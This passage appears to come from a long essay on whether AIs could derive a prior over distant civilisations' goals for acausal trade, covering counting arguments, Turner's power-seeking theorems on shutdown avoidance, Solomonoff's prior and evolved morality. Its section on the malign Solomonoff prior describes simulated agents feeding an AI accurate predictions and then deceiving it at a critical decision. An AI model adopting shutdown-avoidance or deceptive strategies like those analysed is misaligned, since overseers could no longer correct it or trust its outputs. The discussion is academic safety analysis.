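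The murder example is a good reason not to dismiss indifference altogether. But it works because everyone agrees that each suspect is one person, however detailed the description. There is no similar agreement about what counts as one goal. Carlsmith also accepted that evidence about what training favours, if there is any, would matter much more than counting goals.

In the comments on the essay, a critic of counting arguments objected that counting wrong answers proves little when some answers are much more probable than others. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but one can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. A defender replied that one can weight each possibility by its probability, and that most goals still differ from human values under every measure that seems reasonable. The critic later cited an AI that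 played a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right instead of learning to collect the coin. Placing the coin randomly in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed this, although an astronomical number of strange rules would also have fitted the new levels.

The defender claims that the small region of goal space containing human values gets little probability under any reasonable measure. Even if this is right, it is little help to an AI looking for trading partners. The AI needs to know which regions get a lot of probability, and the answer depends on the measure.

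Some people recommend the maximum-entropy prior, which assumes as little as possible beyond what the reasoner already knows. Critics object that someone who used this prior and had never seen a human would have been very confident that humans do not want to survive. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter contain living humans, so a utility function chosen at random would almost certainly rank some other arrangement highest. Humanity is the only civilisation on which anyone on Earth can test the prior. One defender agreed that the prior was a bad place to end but thought it a good place to start, because a reasoner can correct it as evidence comes in. That is reasonable advice for someone who expects evidence, but a reasoner that will never observe another civilisation can correct the prior only with what it knows about physics and its own history.

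### Comparing a goal with its permutations

The prediction about humans concerns what they want for its own sake. If the instrumental convergence thesis is right, even an agent with a random utility function might try to stay alive for a while. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved results of this kind without choosing a distribution over goals.

Suppose a robot can either shut down for good or stay on and settle permanently in room A or room B. If its reward function gives 3 to shutdown, 2 to room A and 1 to room B, it will choose to shut down. But there are six ways to assign these rewards to the three outcomes, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of them. In the other four, the robot does better by staying on. The counts are the same for any three different rewards.

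Turner and colleagues call the set of all such rearrangements the orbit of a reward function. They showed that, under certain conditions, if the options available after one action include a copy of those available after another, the first action is best for at least as many members of every orbit as the second. Because this holds for every orbit, the result does not require deciding how probable different orbits are. A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), found that in one small environment at least three-quarters of every orbit favours avoiding shutdown, whereas the earlier theorem had guaranteed only half. It added that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

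The theorems still rely on indifference within each orbit. In a footnote, Turner and colleagues acknowledge that "most" gives every rearrangement the same weight, although some may be more likely than others. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The theorems cover only optimal behaviour in environments with finitely many states, and Turner and colleagues caution that the results do not prove that superintelligent AIs will seek power.

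*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* shows how much depends on what one counts by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements of the agent's rewards favour going there. Treating all these states as one, on the grounds that a sophisticated agent would see they are much the same, would mean giving up counting states, which was the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown. The paper also points out that a robot that prefers to shut down will do so, however many rearrangements of its rewards would have made it stay on. The count matters only if the robot could easily have ended up with one of those rearrangements instead, and the theorems do not address that.

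The theorems would be of little use for deriving a prior over final goals even if all rearrangements were equally likely. In the robot example, shutdown, room A and room B each get the highest reward in two of the six rearrangements. So one can predict that the robot will probably stay on, but not which room has the higher reward.

### What indifference leaves to trade on

Suppose a reasoner sets these objections aside, lists a million possible outcomes, and considers each equally likely to be a given agent's favourite. On this prior, each outcome is the favourite of about one agent in a million, so an AI that produces one of them to benefit strangers will almost never give them exactly what they want.

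It might still come close. The share of agents that would lose no more than 10 per cent, the example used earlier to define a cluster, depends on how the reasoner assigns values to outcomes. If it draws the values from a bell curve, fewer than one agent in 10,000 would be this satisfied with any given outcome. If it draws them uniformly between 0 and 1, the share is about 10 per cent. That is a large cluster, but it is the same size for every outcome, so an AI that ignored strangers and produced whatever it wanted for itself would satisfy just as many agents.

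Under any prior that stays the same when outcomes are swapped, every outcome has the same expected value to a stranger, so an AI that wanted to help strangers would have no reason to choose one outcome over another. This confirms the 2012 objector's worry about a space of goals without structure.

A reasoner can use a prior to choose one favour over another only if the prior gives outcomes unequal probabilities. The reasoner can get such a prior by giving equal probability to something other than outcomes. For example, in the networks that learned addition, giving every parameter setting the same probability can make some functions far more probable than others. Applying the same idea to the programs that could specify a goal gives more probability to goals with short descriptions.

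## Higher probability for simpler goals

A goal's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity (*K*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its utility function on a given computer. The program takes an outcome as input and prints its utility. Theorists give the goal a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves the weight. A 20-bit goal gets a weight of about one in a million, and a 30-bit goal gets about one in a billion.

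Each program's weight is the probability of producing it by coin flips. For example, the chance that the first 20 flips spell out a particular 20-bit program is 2⁻²⁰. No program may be the beginning of a longer one, because the computer could not otherwise detect where the program ends. This restriction also keeps the total weight of all programs from exceeding 1. So the prior still relies on indifference, but about the bits of a program instead of about goals.

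### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of description length, used these weights to build a general method of prediction. The method uses a universal computer, which can imitate any other computer given suitable instructions. Each program for this computer has a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, and the probability of a string of bits is the total weight of all the programs that print it. If only three programs printed a certain string, and they were 5, 6 and 8 bits long, its probability would be 1/32 + 1/64 + 1/256, or about 5 per cent. To predict the bit after 0101, the method compares the totals for 01010 and 01011. If the first total is three times the second, the probability that the next bit is 0 is 75 per cent.

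Longer programs that print a string also add to its probability, but only a little. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives the standard result that this probability is within a constant factor of 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is the length of the shortest program that prints the string.

The method works well when there is plenty of data. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a proof that if a program generates a sequence without randomness, the number of wrong predictions the method makes is at most a multiple of the sequence's description length. The method therefore eventually stops making mistakes.

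The simplicity prior avoids one problem with a uniform distribution over goals. Goals on an endless list can't all have the same positive probability, but weights that shrink with description length can all be positive and still have a finite total. Any probabilities that add up to 1 over an endless list put at least 99 per cent of the total on some finite set of goals. The simplicity rule also determines which goals are in that set, without using any facts about physics or history. This makes it the best formal candidate for a prior that a reasoner could derive from logic alone.

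No AI could calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly, however. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026) gives a short proof that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence by always adding a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 50 per cent. The predictor never learns this sequence, so no computable method can eventually learn every computable sequence. AIs would have to use approximations, and *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that computable approximations lose the universal convergence that made the prior attractive. Two AIs that accepted Solomonoff's reasoning might still approximate the prior differently.

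### Changing the computer

A more serious problem is that description lengths depend on the computer. The invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal computers *U* and *V*, there is a constant *c* such that

|*K*ᵤ(*x*) − *K*ᵥ(*x*)| ≤ *c* for every *x*.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program that makes *U* imitate *V*. With the interpreter in front of it, any program for *V* also runs on *U*. The shortest description on *U* is therefore never longer than the shortest description on *V* plus the interpreter. The same holds with *U* and *V* swapped, and *c* is the length of the longer of the two interpreters.

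Suppose *c* is 15 bits. Goal A takes 20 bits to describe on *U* and goal B takes 30, so A gets 1,024 times as much weight as B. On *V*, A takes 33 bits and B takes 22, so B gets 2,048 times as much weight as A. A's description is 13 bits longer on *V* than on *U* and B's is 8 bits shorter, so both changes are within the limit. Two AIs could follow the same rule correctly, one using *U* and the other *V*, and the first would do favours for agents that want A while the second did them for agents that want B. Their odds of A against B would differ by a factor of 2²¹, or about two million.

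The length of a program can differ by much more than 15 bits between existing programming languages. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* lists the program lengths needed to run Conway's Game of Life in different languages as 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The longest program is 720 bits longer than the shortest, so a universe with these rules would get more than 10²¹⁶ times as much weight in one language as in another.

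A large enough gap would remain after the change from *U* to *V*. If A takes 20 bits on *U* and B takes ten million, B can be shorter than A on *V* only if the two interpreters together are about ten million bits long. The prior can therefore support the claim that any one extremely complicated goal is less probable than a very simple one, at least on computers that people would ordinarily use. But it can't give a stable ranking of goals of similar complexity, and an AI looking for trading partners would have to choose among those.

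Evidence would also reduce the disagreement. Suppose the AIs in the example could make a dozen independent observations, each twice as probable if a certain stranger wants A as if it wants B. Even the AI that started from *V* would then think A more likely. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* notes that priors based on different computers converge in this way as data accumulate. But a reasoner that will never observe another civilisation won't get these data.

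Sterkenburg adds that the theorem is reassuring only if the two computers are chosen first. The constant then becomes small by comparison as the strings get longer. If someone picks the string first and the computers afterwards, the difference between the string's two description lengths can be arbitrarily large. A reasoner that wants to know the probability of one particular goal is in this second position, since it hasn't been told which computer to use.

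### The search for a natural computer

Some computers seem obviously contrived. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), gives the example of a string of a million random bits. An ordinary computer almost certainly has no short program for this string, so the string's probability is about 2 to the power of minus one million. A second computer could be built to print the string when its input is a single 0, and to pass the rest of the input to the ordinary computer when the input starts with 1. The second computer is still universal, because it can run every program, but it gives the string a probability of more than 1/2. The same trick would make any chosen goal more probable than all the others combined.

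Müller looked for a principled reason to prefer the ordinary computer to the contrived one. The contrived computer needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the reverse takes about a million bits. He therefore imagined a random walk among universal computers. After reading a random bit, a computer treats the rest of its input as some other computer would, so each bit is a step in the walk. If the walk eventually spent a stable share of its time at each computer, those shares would give a natural prior over computers. Contrived computers would get little probability because the walk would rarely reach them.

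Müller proved that no such stable shares exist. There is an endless chain of computers in which each almost always turns into a slightly modified copy of itself, and a walk that starts at the beginning of this chain has at least a 28 per cent chance of never returning. Some smaller sets of computers do have stable shares, but then the result depends on the set. Relabelling the outputs of all the computers in such a set produces another set that works equally well. If the outputs stand for goals, the second set might give staples the probability that the first gave paperclips. Müller argued that every attempt to remove the dependence on the computer must fail because things can always be encoded as strings in more than one way.

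Leike and Hutter showed how much a badly chosen prior can harm AIXI, the ideal reward-maximising agent mentioned earlier. They took an arbitrary computable rule of behaviour, such as doing nothing, and constructed a prior that gives high probability to a world where breaking the rule means zero reward forever. AIXI then obeys the rule as long as it expects a reasonable reward for doing so. It never finds out what disobeying would do, so its belief never weakens. They call such a prior dogmatic.

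One might try to exclude such priors by requiring that the chosen computer and some reference computer can imitate each other with short interpreters, but Leike and Hutter object that this just moves the choice to the reference computer. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions another remedy, which is to make the agent explore more, so that it sometimes breaks the rule and sees that nothing terrible happens. But an AI cannot explore civilisations that it can't reach, so it could not correct a dogmatic prior about their goals.

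Averaging over computers doesn't help either, because someone still has to choose the weights. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) proved that a weighted mixture of the Solomonoff priors for all universal computers is itself the Solomonoff prior for some universal computer.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) avoids the choice by counting as predictions only statements that hold for every universal computer. This rule is sensible, but under it the AIs in the example could not predict whether A or B is more common. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one reference machine as a Schelling point, the option people pick when each is trying to match the others. Researchers can do this by publishing their choice, but AIs that have never been in contact would all have to think of the same machine independently.

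Simplicity also probably has little to do with the method's success at prediction. Sterkenburg points out that one can construct exactly the same priors without coin flips or program lengths, by giving weights directly to the hypotheses in a very broad class. The long-run guarantee depends on every hypothesis in the class getting some weight, not on the simple ones getting more, so it is no evidence that simple goals are common.

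The LessWrong post *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* imagines an agent that cares about all possible universes and weights each by Solomonoff's prior, which depends on a choice of computer. The agent's actions depend only on the product of the weight and the utility, so changing the computer has the same effect as changing what the agent wants. One commenter on the post concluded that the choice of prior is as arbitrary as the choice of utility function, and differs between agents in the same way. If so, AIs with different goals have no reason to expect to share a prior.

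### Goals, agents and universes

Even with an agreed computer, a reasoner would have to decide what to describe. It could apply the weights to goals themselves, to the programs of agents that have those goals, or to the laws of universes in which such agents arise.

Human values get a low probability if the reasoner describes goals directly. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* suggests that human preferences belong to an innate picture of the world, made up mostly of people, their emotions and their dealings with one another. A program that computed human values would have to recognise all of these in any outcome it might be given. The goal of having as many cells as possible switched on in the Game of Life takes far fewer bits to describe.

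Describing goals directly also gives opposite goals nearly the same weight. If utilities run from 0 to 1, the opposite of *u* is 1 − *u*, and a few extra bits turn a program for one into a program for the other. If the reasoner gives them exactly equal weight, every outcome has the same expected value to a stranger, as it did under indifference, because *u* and 1 − *u* always average 1/2. On most computers one of the two goals will have a slightly shorter program, but which one may depend on the computer.

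An agent's program must include the ability to learn and plan as well as a goal. If these abilities work equally well for any goal, they add the same number of bits to every program and don't affect the comparison between goals. But an agent with a short program may end up with a complicated goal. "Find out what your makers want and do it" is probably much shorter than a full account of what the makers want. An agent with this program would acquire human values if humans made it and octopus values if intelligent octopuses did, so its goal couldn't be predicted from its program alone.

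The third possibility is to describe universes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* estimates that it might take about 16 bytes to specify the Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a rule for reading the output. It gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range for a universe with agents. These figures are guesses, especially the 8 of the 16 bytes assigned to the starting pattern. But if simple laws can lead to evolution, a short program can contain a huge number of creatures with complicated values.

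A civilisation's values can take more bits to describe than the laws of its universe, because a program that simulates the universe and prints those values also needs an address specifying where to look. Suppose a universe's laws take 8,000 bits and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ places where a civilisation might be. A typical address then takes about 1,000 bits, so describing one civilisation's values this way takes at least 9,000 bits. If there is no shorter way, these values get a weight of about 2⁻⁹⁰⁰⁰. A goal that takes 100 bits to describe directly gets a vastly higher weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

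The comparison changes if the reasoner weights universes instead of goals, and then counts the agents inside them. Suppose one civilisation in ten in this universe has values close to human ones, though no two are identical, and none has the 100-bit goal. The region around human values then gets a tenth of this universe's weight, and the 100-bit goal gets none. Complex human values can therefore be common under this method even if they are extremely improbable when the reasoner weights goals directly by the length of their descriptions.

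The reasoner could also weight universes but, within each one, give less weight to civilisations whose location takes more information to specify. This has odd effects, because a large round number may be easier to specify than a smaller irregular one. A civilisation that arose after exactly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps of a simulation would count for far more than one that arose a random number of steps earlier. In the discussion of *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, the post's author defended a penalty for remote places, arguing that Boltzmann brains, minds that form by chance fluctuations, would otherwise dominate the calculation. A critic agreed that some penalty was necessary but asked why it should be this one, and doubted that moments with simple coordinates deserve much more concern than others of the same order of magnitude.

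The address may also be very long. A commenter on another post, *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT*, suspected that finding and interpreting a piece of computer memory inside a simulated universe often takes more data than describing the universe and the memory's contents separately. The same could be true of a civilisation's values.

For trade, counting agents equally makes more sense than giving less weight to those whose location takes longer to describe, because an agent can return a favour wherever it lives. But the reasoner then has to know what the inhabitants of a universe want, and it can't infer that from the length of the universe's laws.

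### Agents that influence the prior

If simulated universes contain intelligent agents, those agents might affect the prior itself. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out an argument for this by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Suppose an AI uses the prior to predict what a person will type next. One program could predict correctly by simulating our universe and picking out the typing. Another could simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and copy the typing to where the program reads its output. If the other universe is simple enough, the second program may be shorter and so get more weight. The inhabitants could predict accurately for a long time, then give a false answer when the AI relied on the prediction for an important decision.

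The essay argues that such programs could compete with honest ones. By the time an AI makes an important decision with the prior, it will have taken in at least a million bytes of information, so any program that fits this information must be long. Describing a universe with agents takes at most about 1,000 of these bytes. The agents could also concentrate on AIs that use a computer on which the agents' universe has a short description. The essay's rough guess is that between one in a million and one in a billion universes have AIs that do this, which would let the agents put a million to a billion times as much predictive effort into each universe they care about.

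The essay argues that a program that predicts honestly and then starts lying need not be more complicated than one that stays honest, because the program contains only the laws of a universe, with no instruction to lie. The universe's inhabitants decide for themselves what to do. They might decide not to simulate other universes, since the computing power could go to something they value. The essay leaves this as an open empirical question.

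Another objection is that agents with different goals would pull the predictions in different directions, so their effects would cancel out. But weight falls so steeply with length that one simple universe may have most of the influence. Even if a hundred universes were equally influential, each could intervene with a probability of 1 per cent, and all might prefer this to a stalemate.

An AI that used the prior to estimate the goals of distant civilisations would be reasoning in a circle. If the argument is right, the estimate depends partly on what simulated agents want the AI to believe. These agents would gain by making their own goals look common, since the AI would then do them more favours. To correct for this, the AI would have to know what the agents want, which is what it hoped to learn from the prior. The essay assumes only that most agents seek influence, and it warns that guesses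 about their further preferences are likely to be wrong. It also allows that none of this may matter in practice, because the prior is so hard to compute.

### How many programs would trade

A list of the agents in short programs would still not show which of them engage in acausal trade. One sceptic has proposed starting with every program in some very simple language, instead of imagining a set of agents already inclined to cooperate. Programs that trade successfully might be very rare, and might be vastly outnumbered by programs that misunderstand their situation and "trade" with partners that don't exist. The sceptic gave no figures but wanted someone to model this.

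Most short programs probably contain no agents, but this rarity alone would not decide the question, because an AI can safely ignore programs without agents. A bigger problem is that an AI could give up resources for a partner that doesn't exist, get nothing in return, and never find out. To avoid this, it needs some evidence about which agents exist. An AI that knows the physics of its own universe can at least exclude every program with different laws and try to work out what kinds of creatures the rest produce.

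## What evolution could tell us about the goals of civilisations

The method jsalvatier suggested in 2012 is a chain of inferences. Physics determines which planets form. Life begins on some of them, natural selection turns some of that life into social animals, and a few social species develop civilisations, which have values and may build AIs. A mistake at any step affects every later conclusion.

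The link from physics to planets is the most secure, because astronomers can check their models against thousands of planets around other stars. The link from planets to life is much weaker, because life has been found only on Earth. How common life is mostly affects whether there is anyone to trade with. It has less effect on a prior over goals, because a cluster can hold the same share of civilisations whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion.

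Estimates of how often life begins are still worth examining, because the researchers who make them have had to work out how much they can learn from a single example. A reasoner that knows only its own civilisation has the same problem when it estimates what other civilisations value.

### Life's early start on Earth

Life seems to have begun soon after Earth became habitable. According to *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025), Earth had liquid water about 4.4 billion years ago. The oldest undisputed microfossils are 3.465 billion years old, and carbon in 4.1-billion-year-old crystals may be a trace of earlier life. This early start could suggest that life starts easily on planets like Earth, but it does not establish it.

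In *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011), Spiegel and Turner tested this conclusion with a simple model in which life begins on a habitable planet at a constant average rate, λ. If λ is high, life almost certainly starts early. If λ is very low, life usually never starts, but on the rare planets where it does, it is equally likely to start at any time. An early start is therefore some evidence that λ is high.

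The strength of the evidence depends on how late life could have started. Life on Earth took nearly four billion years to produce anyone who wondered about its origin. If evolution always takes that long, a planet of Earth's age where life had started late would have no observers yet, so people would observe an early start even if λ were very low.

Let Δ*t*₁ be the longest time life can have taken to appear on Earth, and Δ*t*₂ the longest it could have taken while still leaving enough time for people to evolve. An early start is then about Δ*t*₂/Δ*t*₁ times as probable if λ is high as if λ is very low. In Spiegel and Turner's optimistic case, these times are 0.2 and 3 billion years, which gives a ratio of 15. In a more conservative case, they are 0.8 and 0.9 billion years, which gives a ratio of only 1.1, so the early start is almost no evidence that λ is high.

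The answer also depends on the prior over λ. When Spiegel and Turner spread the probability evenly over λ, life came out common, but when they spread it evenly over 1/λ, the average waiting time, life came out rare. In both cases the evidence hardly changed what the prior already implied. The choice of scale matters here, as it did for art and knowledge. They preferred to spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of λ, which gives every power of ten an equal share. The evidence then made a difference, but even in the optimistic case it left a 12 per cent chance that λ is less than one per billion years. This chance grows if the prior allows lower values.

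Later work has strengthened the case for a fast start. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treated the time intelligence takes to evolve as unknown rather than fixed. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, applied the formula from that analysis to a new estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things lived 4.2 billion years ago. With these dates, the odds in favour of a fast start are at least the lifespan of Earth's biosphere divided by twice the time life took to appear, which is 5.3 billion years divided by 0.4 billion, or about 13 to 1. Fossils 3.7 billion years old had given odds of only 3.8 to 1. Kipping acknowledges that the new date may be wrong and that planets like Earth may be rare.

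*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) reaches a similar figure by rejecting the selection effect. It argues that Earth was a typical lifeless planet before life began, so what happened next is fair evidence about other such planets. With equal priors, this makes a fast start more than 91 per cent probable. The argument is doubtful, because nobody would have picked Earth for study if life had not begun there.

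Odds of 13 to 1 raise a probability of 50 per cent to 93 per cent. But someone who initially thought a fast start was a thousand times less likely than a slow one would end up giving it a probability of only about 1 per cent. So Kipping's result is compatible with the conclusion of *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) that life's early start does not rule out life being very rare.

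Brewer and colleagues also considered what people can learn from their own existence. Suppose Alice knows nothing else about life in the universe. Under one rule, she should favour any hypothesis on which someone exactly like her is more likely to exist somewhere. With this rule and a logarithmic prior, she should be 99.9 per cent sure that life begins on more than one in a thousand suitable planets. Brewer and colleagues find this absurdly confident. They add that Alice must also regard herself as a random selection from all observers. A crowded universe makes it more likely that she exists, but less likely that she is the observer selected. The two effects cancel, so she learns only that observers are probable enough that at least one would be expected somewhere.

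Spiegel and Turner note that a second, independent origin of life would be much better evidence, because people would exist even if life had begun only once in the galaxy.

### Traits that evolved more than once

The closest we have to a second case for values is convergent evolution, in which several lineages on Earth evolve the same trait independently. Octopuses and vertebrates, for instance, both have eyes with a lens and a retina, although their last common ancestor had nothing so complex. People could have evolved and wondered about aliens even if octopuses were blind, so the octopus eye is evidence that a planet with light and active animals tends to produce eyes. It is weaker evidence than a second planet would provide, because octopuses and vertebrates use the same genetic code and inherited some of the same genes for building eyes.

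Oesterheld recommended a similar approach to values. Almost all agents in the universe presumably either evolved or were created, directly or indirectly, by agents that did. One can therefore start with human values and ask which of them biological and cultural evolution would favour elsewhere. Oesterheld warned against inventing plausible stories about why human customs must be universal, and found hardly any earlier research on the question.

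Care for relatives is a good candidate. Ants and termites separately evolved colonies in which workers help to raise their mother's young instead of breeding. The biologist William Hamilton explained such behaviour in 1964 by pointing out that relatives share genes. A gene for helping a relative tends to spread if

*r* × *b* > *c*,

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number the relative gains, and *r* measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings, *r* is usually 1/2. An animal that gives up one offspring so that its sister can raise three more will therefore pass on more of its genes, since 1/2 × 3 is greater than 1.

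Reciprocity can evolve among unrelated animals. In the earlier dilemma, an agent could give up one dollar so that another received three. Now the same two agents may play repeatedly, with a probability *w* of another round after each one. Tit-for-tat is the strategy of giving in the first round and then copying the partner's last move. Against a partner who plays it, an agent that never gives receives three dollars in the first round and nothing afterwards. An agent that also plays tit-for-tat gains two dollars a round, for an average total of 2/(1 − *w*) dollars. Giving is therefore the better policy if *w* is more than 1/3.

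These calculations are as valid on other planets as on Earth, and any capable reasoner could do them, so they meet even the requirement that all AIs could derive the prior. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) describes other problems that social animals often face, such as settling a dispute over food or territory without a damaging fight. Many species solve this problem by deferring to the stronger animal or to the one that got there first.

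What evolves still depends on facts that the calculations don't determine. Never giving is also stable, because a lone tit-for-tat player among players who never give loses a dollar to every new partner and gets nothing back. Relatedness, *r*, depends on how a species reproduces. In a colony of clones *r* is 1, and selection could favour much greater self-sacrifice than it does among humans. Animals that scatter millions of eggs in the sea may never be able to tell which offspring are theirs.

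Even parents that care for their young may do so in ways that humans would find horrifying. In published comments on the study by Curry and colleagues, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban mention the burying beetle, which kills some of its larvae and feeds them to the rest. If intelligent animals evolved from something similar, they might regard this as a parent's duty. An AI that had correctly deduced that these animals care for their young would then badly misjudge what they wanted for their offspring.

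### Morals in 60 societies

Curry and colleagues tested whether human cultures approve of behaviours that solve common problems of cooperation. They predicted that people everywhere would consider seven things good: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting property.

They sampled 60 societies in six regions of the world from a large archive of anthropologists' reports. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of reliable material and at least one anthropologist who had lived there for more than a year. Searches for passages on ethics and norms produced 3,460 paragraphs. Two of the authors recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven kinds of behaviour as good or bad. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, then judged the 1,426 paragraphs they had found relevant,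 and the three settled their disagreements by discussion.

They ended up with 962 moral judgements, of which 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of the Pacific, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of the victim. The researchers found approval of respecting property in 54 of the 60 societies, helping relatives in 47, helping one's group in 44, reciprocity in 43, deference in 35, bravery in 32 and fair division in only 9. Some of the gaps probably reflect thin records, since the researchers found more of the seven values in societies whose records had more paragraphs.

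This is good evidence that open disapproval of these kinds of behaviour is rare, but the method made exceptions hard to find. Merely mentioning "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. The property question was whether people disapproved of stealing from their own group "at least", so a society that admired raiding its neighbours would not have counted as an exception. *Gods are watching and so what?* warns that databases of this kind often have systematic gaps, unrepresentative samples of cultures and outdated coding. The theory is also consistent with people condemning one form of cooperation when it interferes with another, which is roughly how Curry and colleagues explain the Chuuk case. The psychologist Paul Bloom wrote in his comment that he was unsure what would refute the theory.

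A more basic limitation for a prior over alien goals is that all 60 societies belong to one species with one evolutionary history. Their agreement may help distinguish human nature from local custom, but it is still evidence from a single planet.

The study also does not show what people do when these values conflict. Curry and colleagues could not measure how strongly each society held each value, though they had the impression that some put family before the group and others did the reverse. Seven values can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so two societies that approved of all seven could still disagree about almost any difficult case. The philosopher David Wong gives an example from within one tradition. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi said that a son should follow what is right rather than his father.

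Some of the strongest moral feelings may have little to do with cooperation. Bloom mentions the treatment of corpses and many rules about sex. He suspects that much of sexual morality is a biological accident that arises because people apply a feeling of disgust that evolved for other purposes. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* also objects that the theory neglects disgust. Curry and colleagues reply that many sexual rules may turn out to be products or by-products of cooperation, but they agree that nobody yet understands the subject well. An alien that knew the theory of cooperation and nothing else about humans would be unlikely to guess these rules.

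### What evolved agents want for distant places

Many widely shared values are also unsuited to trade. Parents in every society may love their children, but each parent loves different children, just as two AIs that both want to survive each want a different AI to survive. Similarly, *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* finds that people favour their own nation to a similar degree everywhere, and suggests that culture may matter more for how they treat strangers in general. An AI in another galaxy can do nothing for a particular family or nation here.

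Oesterheld distinguished values about an agent's surroundings from values about distant places, and argued that only the second kind matters for cooperation between civilisations that never meet. For example, someone may want drugs to be legal and still dislike it when a friend uses them. A distant AI can ignore the feeling about the friend and consider only what people want for societies they will never see.

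According to construal level theory in psychology, people think about remote things more abstractly and judge them more by their central features than by details. Oesterheld expected other civilisations to share this tendency, which might make their goals easier to guess. Every animal has to deal with its immediate surroundings, but only some need to plan for the distant future or trade over long distances, and a species probably can't build a civilisation without doing so.

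In a 2013 study that Oesterheld cites, the psychologist Paul Bain and colleagues asked people how changes such as legalising marijuana or limiting climate change would affect society in 2050. Participants predicted effects on crime, wealth, technology and people's character, but only the prediction that people would be more caring and moral was reliably associated with support for a change. Other research Oesterheld cites suggests that abstract thinking makes people care less about loyalty, authority and purity. If so, people thinking about distant civilisations would care less about loyalty to the group and deference to superiors, two of the seven values in the study of 60 societies.

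Oesterheld treated these findings as an illustration, not as a basis for action. Participants may have valued caring people mainly because such people make others happier. He also pointed out that a devout Jain and a devout Salafist Muslim may have very different ideas of benevolence. An AI that had somehow deduced that most civilisations want distant societies to be benevolent would still have to decide what a benevolent society does.

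Agents who cooperate acausally may also be unusual members of their civilisations. In surveys of LessWrong and related communities, where acausal cooperation is best known, respondents are overwhelmingly liberal and show more concern for animals than the average Westerner. Oesterheld considered this weak evidence about cooperators elsewhere, because it may only reflect how the idea spread on Earth. If the idea became popular, later supporters might have more ordinary values.

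### Runaway selection and historical accident

Evolution can also produce preferences that are very hard to predict. The 2012 objector mentioned Fisherian runaway, a process that usually concerns mate choice and is named after the biologist and statistician R. A. Fisher.

Suppose some females in a species of bird happen to prefer males with slightly longer tails. These males have more offspring. Because choosy females tend to mate with long-tailed males, their chicks tend to inherit genes for both a long tail and the preference for one. When the long-tailed sons attract more mates, they pass on both sets of genes, so the preference spreads along with the tails. As the preference becomes more common, even longer tails gain an advantage. The process stops when tails become so cumbersome that the harm to survival cancels out the gain in matings.

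A simple model shows how arbitrary the result can be. Let *t* be how much longer a male's tail is than the length that is best for survival. Suppose his chance of surviving is proportional to e^(−*t*²/2) and his success with females to e^(*at*), where *a* measures how strongly females prefer long tails. His expected number of offspring is highest when *t* = *a*. Selection therefore favours a different tail length for each value of *a*, and a negative value leads to tails shorter than is best for survival. The physical environment determines the best length for survival but not *a*, so two populations of the same species on identical planets could develop opposite preferences.

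Runaway selection has limits. If choosing a mate takes females time or exposes them to predators, selection will tend to weaken the preference. The objector also conceded that runaway selection presumably cannot lead to immediate self-annihilation, since each step requires animals that live long enough to breed. But this constraint excludes very little. Even if it and similar constraints eliminated 999 of every 1,000 goals from a list of 2¹⁰⁰, about 2⁹⁰ would remain.

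A preference about mates is also very different from a goal for the universe. A peahen can prefer males with showy tails without wanting such tails to exist throughout the galaxy. The argument is stronger for a civilisation's sense of beauty, which may partly derive from such preferences. One could then predict that many civilisations want distant places to be beautiful, but not what they would find beautiful.

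Wong suggests that some cultural practices spread by chance and not because they help people cooperate. Even ideas of fairness may depend on who has the power to promote them. Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another to earn a sum of money. The player who had done more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, and the other thought it fairer to divide it equally. Two societies with the same evolved psychology might therefore adopt different rules because different groups won an early struggle for power.

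Such accidents need not scatter values evenly. If civilisations on different planets combine the same few concerns in different ways, their values could form Oesterheld's single compact region, where a near miss still benefits someone. Kin selection and reciprocity give some reason to expect shared concerns, but much less reason to expect any particular combination of them to be common.

### What one civilisation supports

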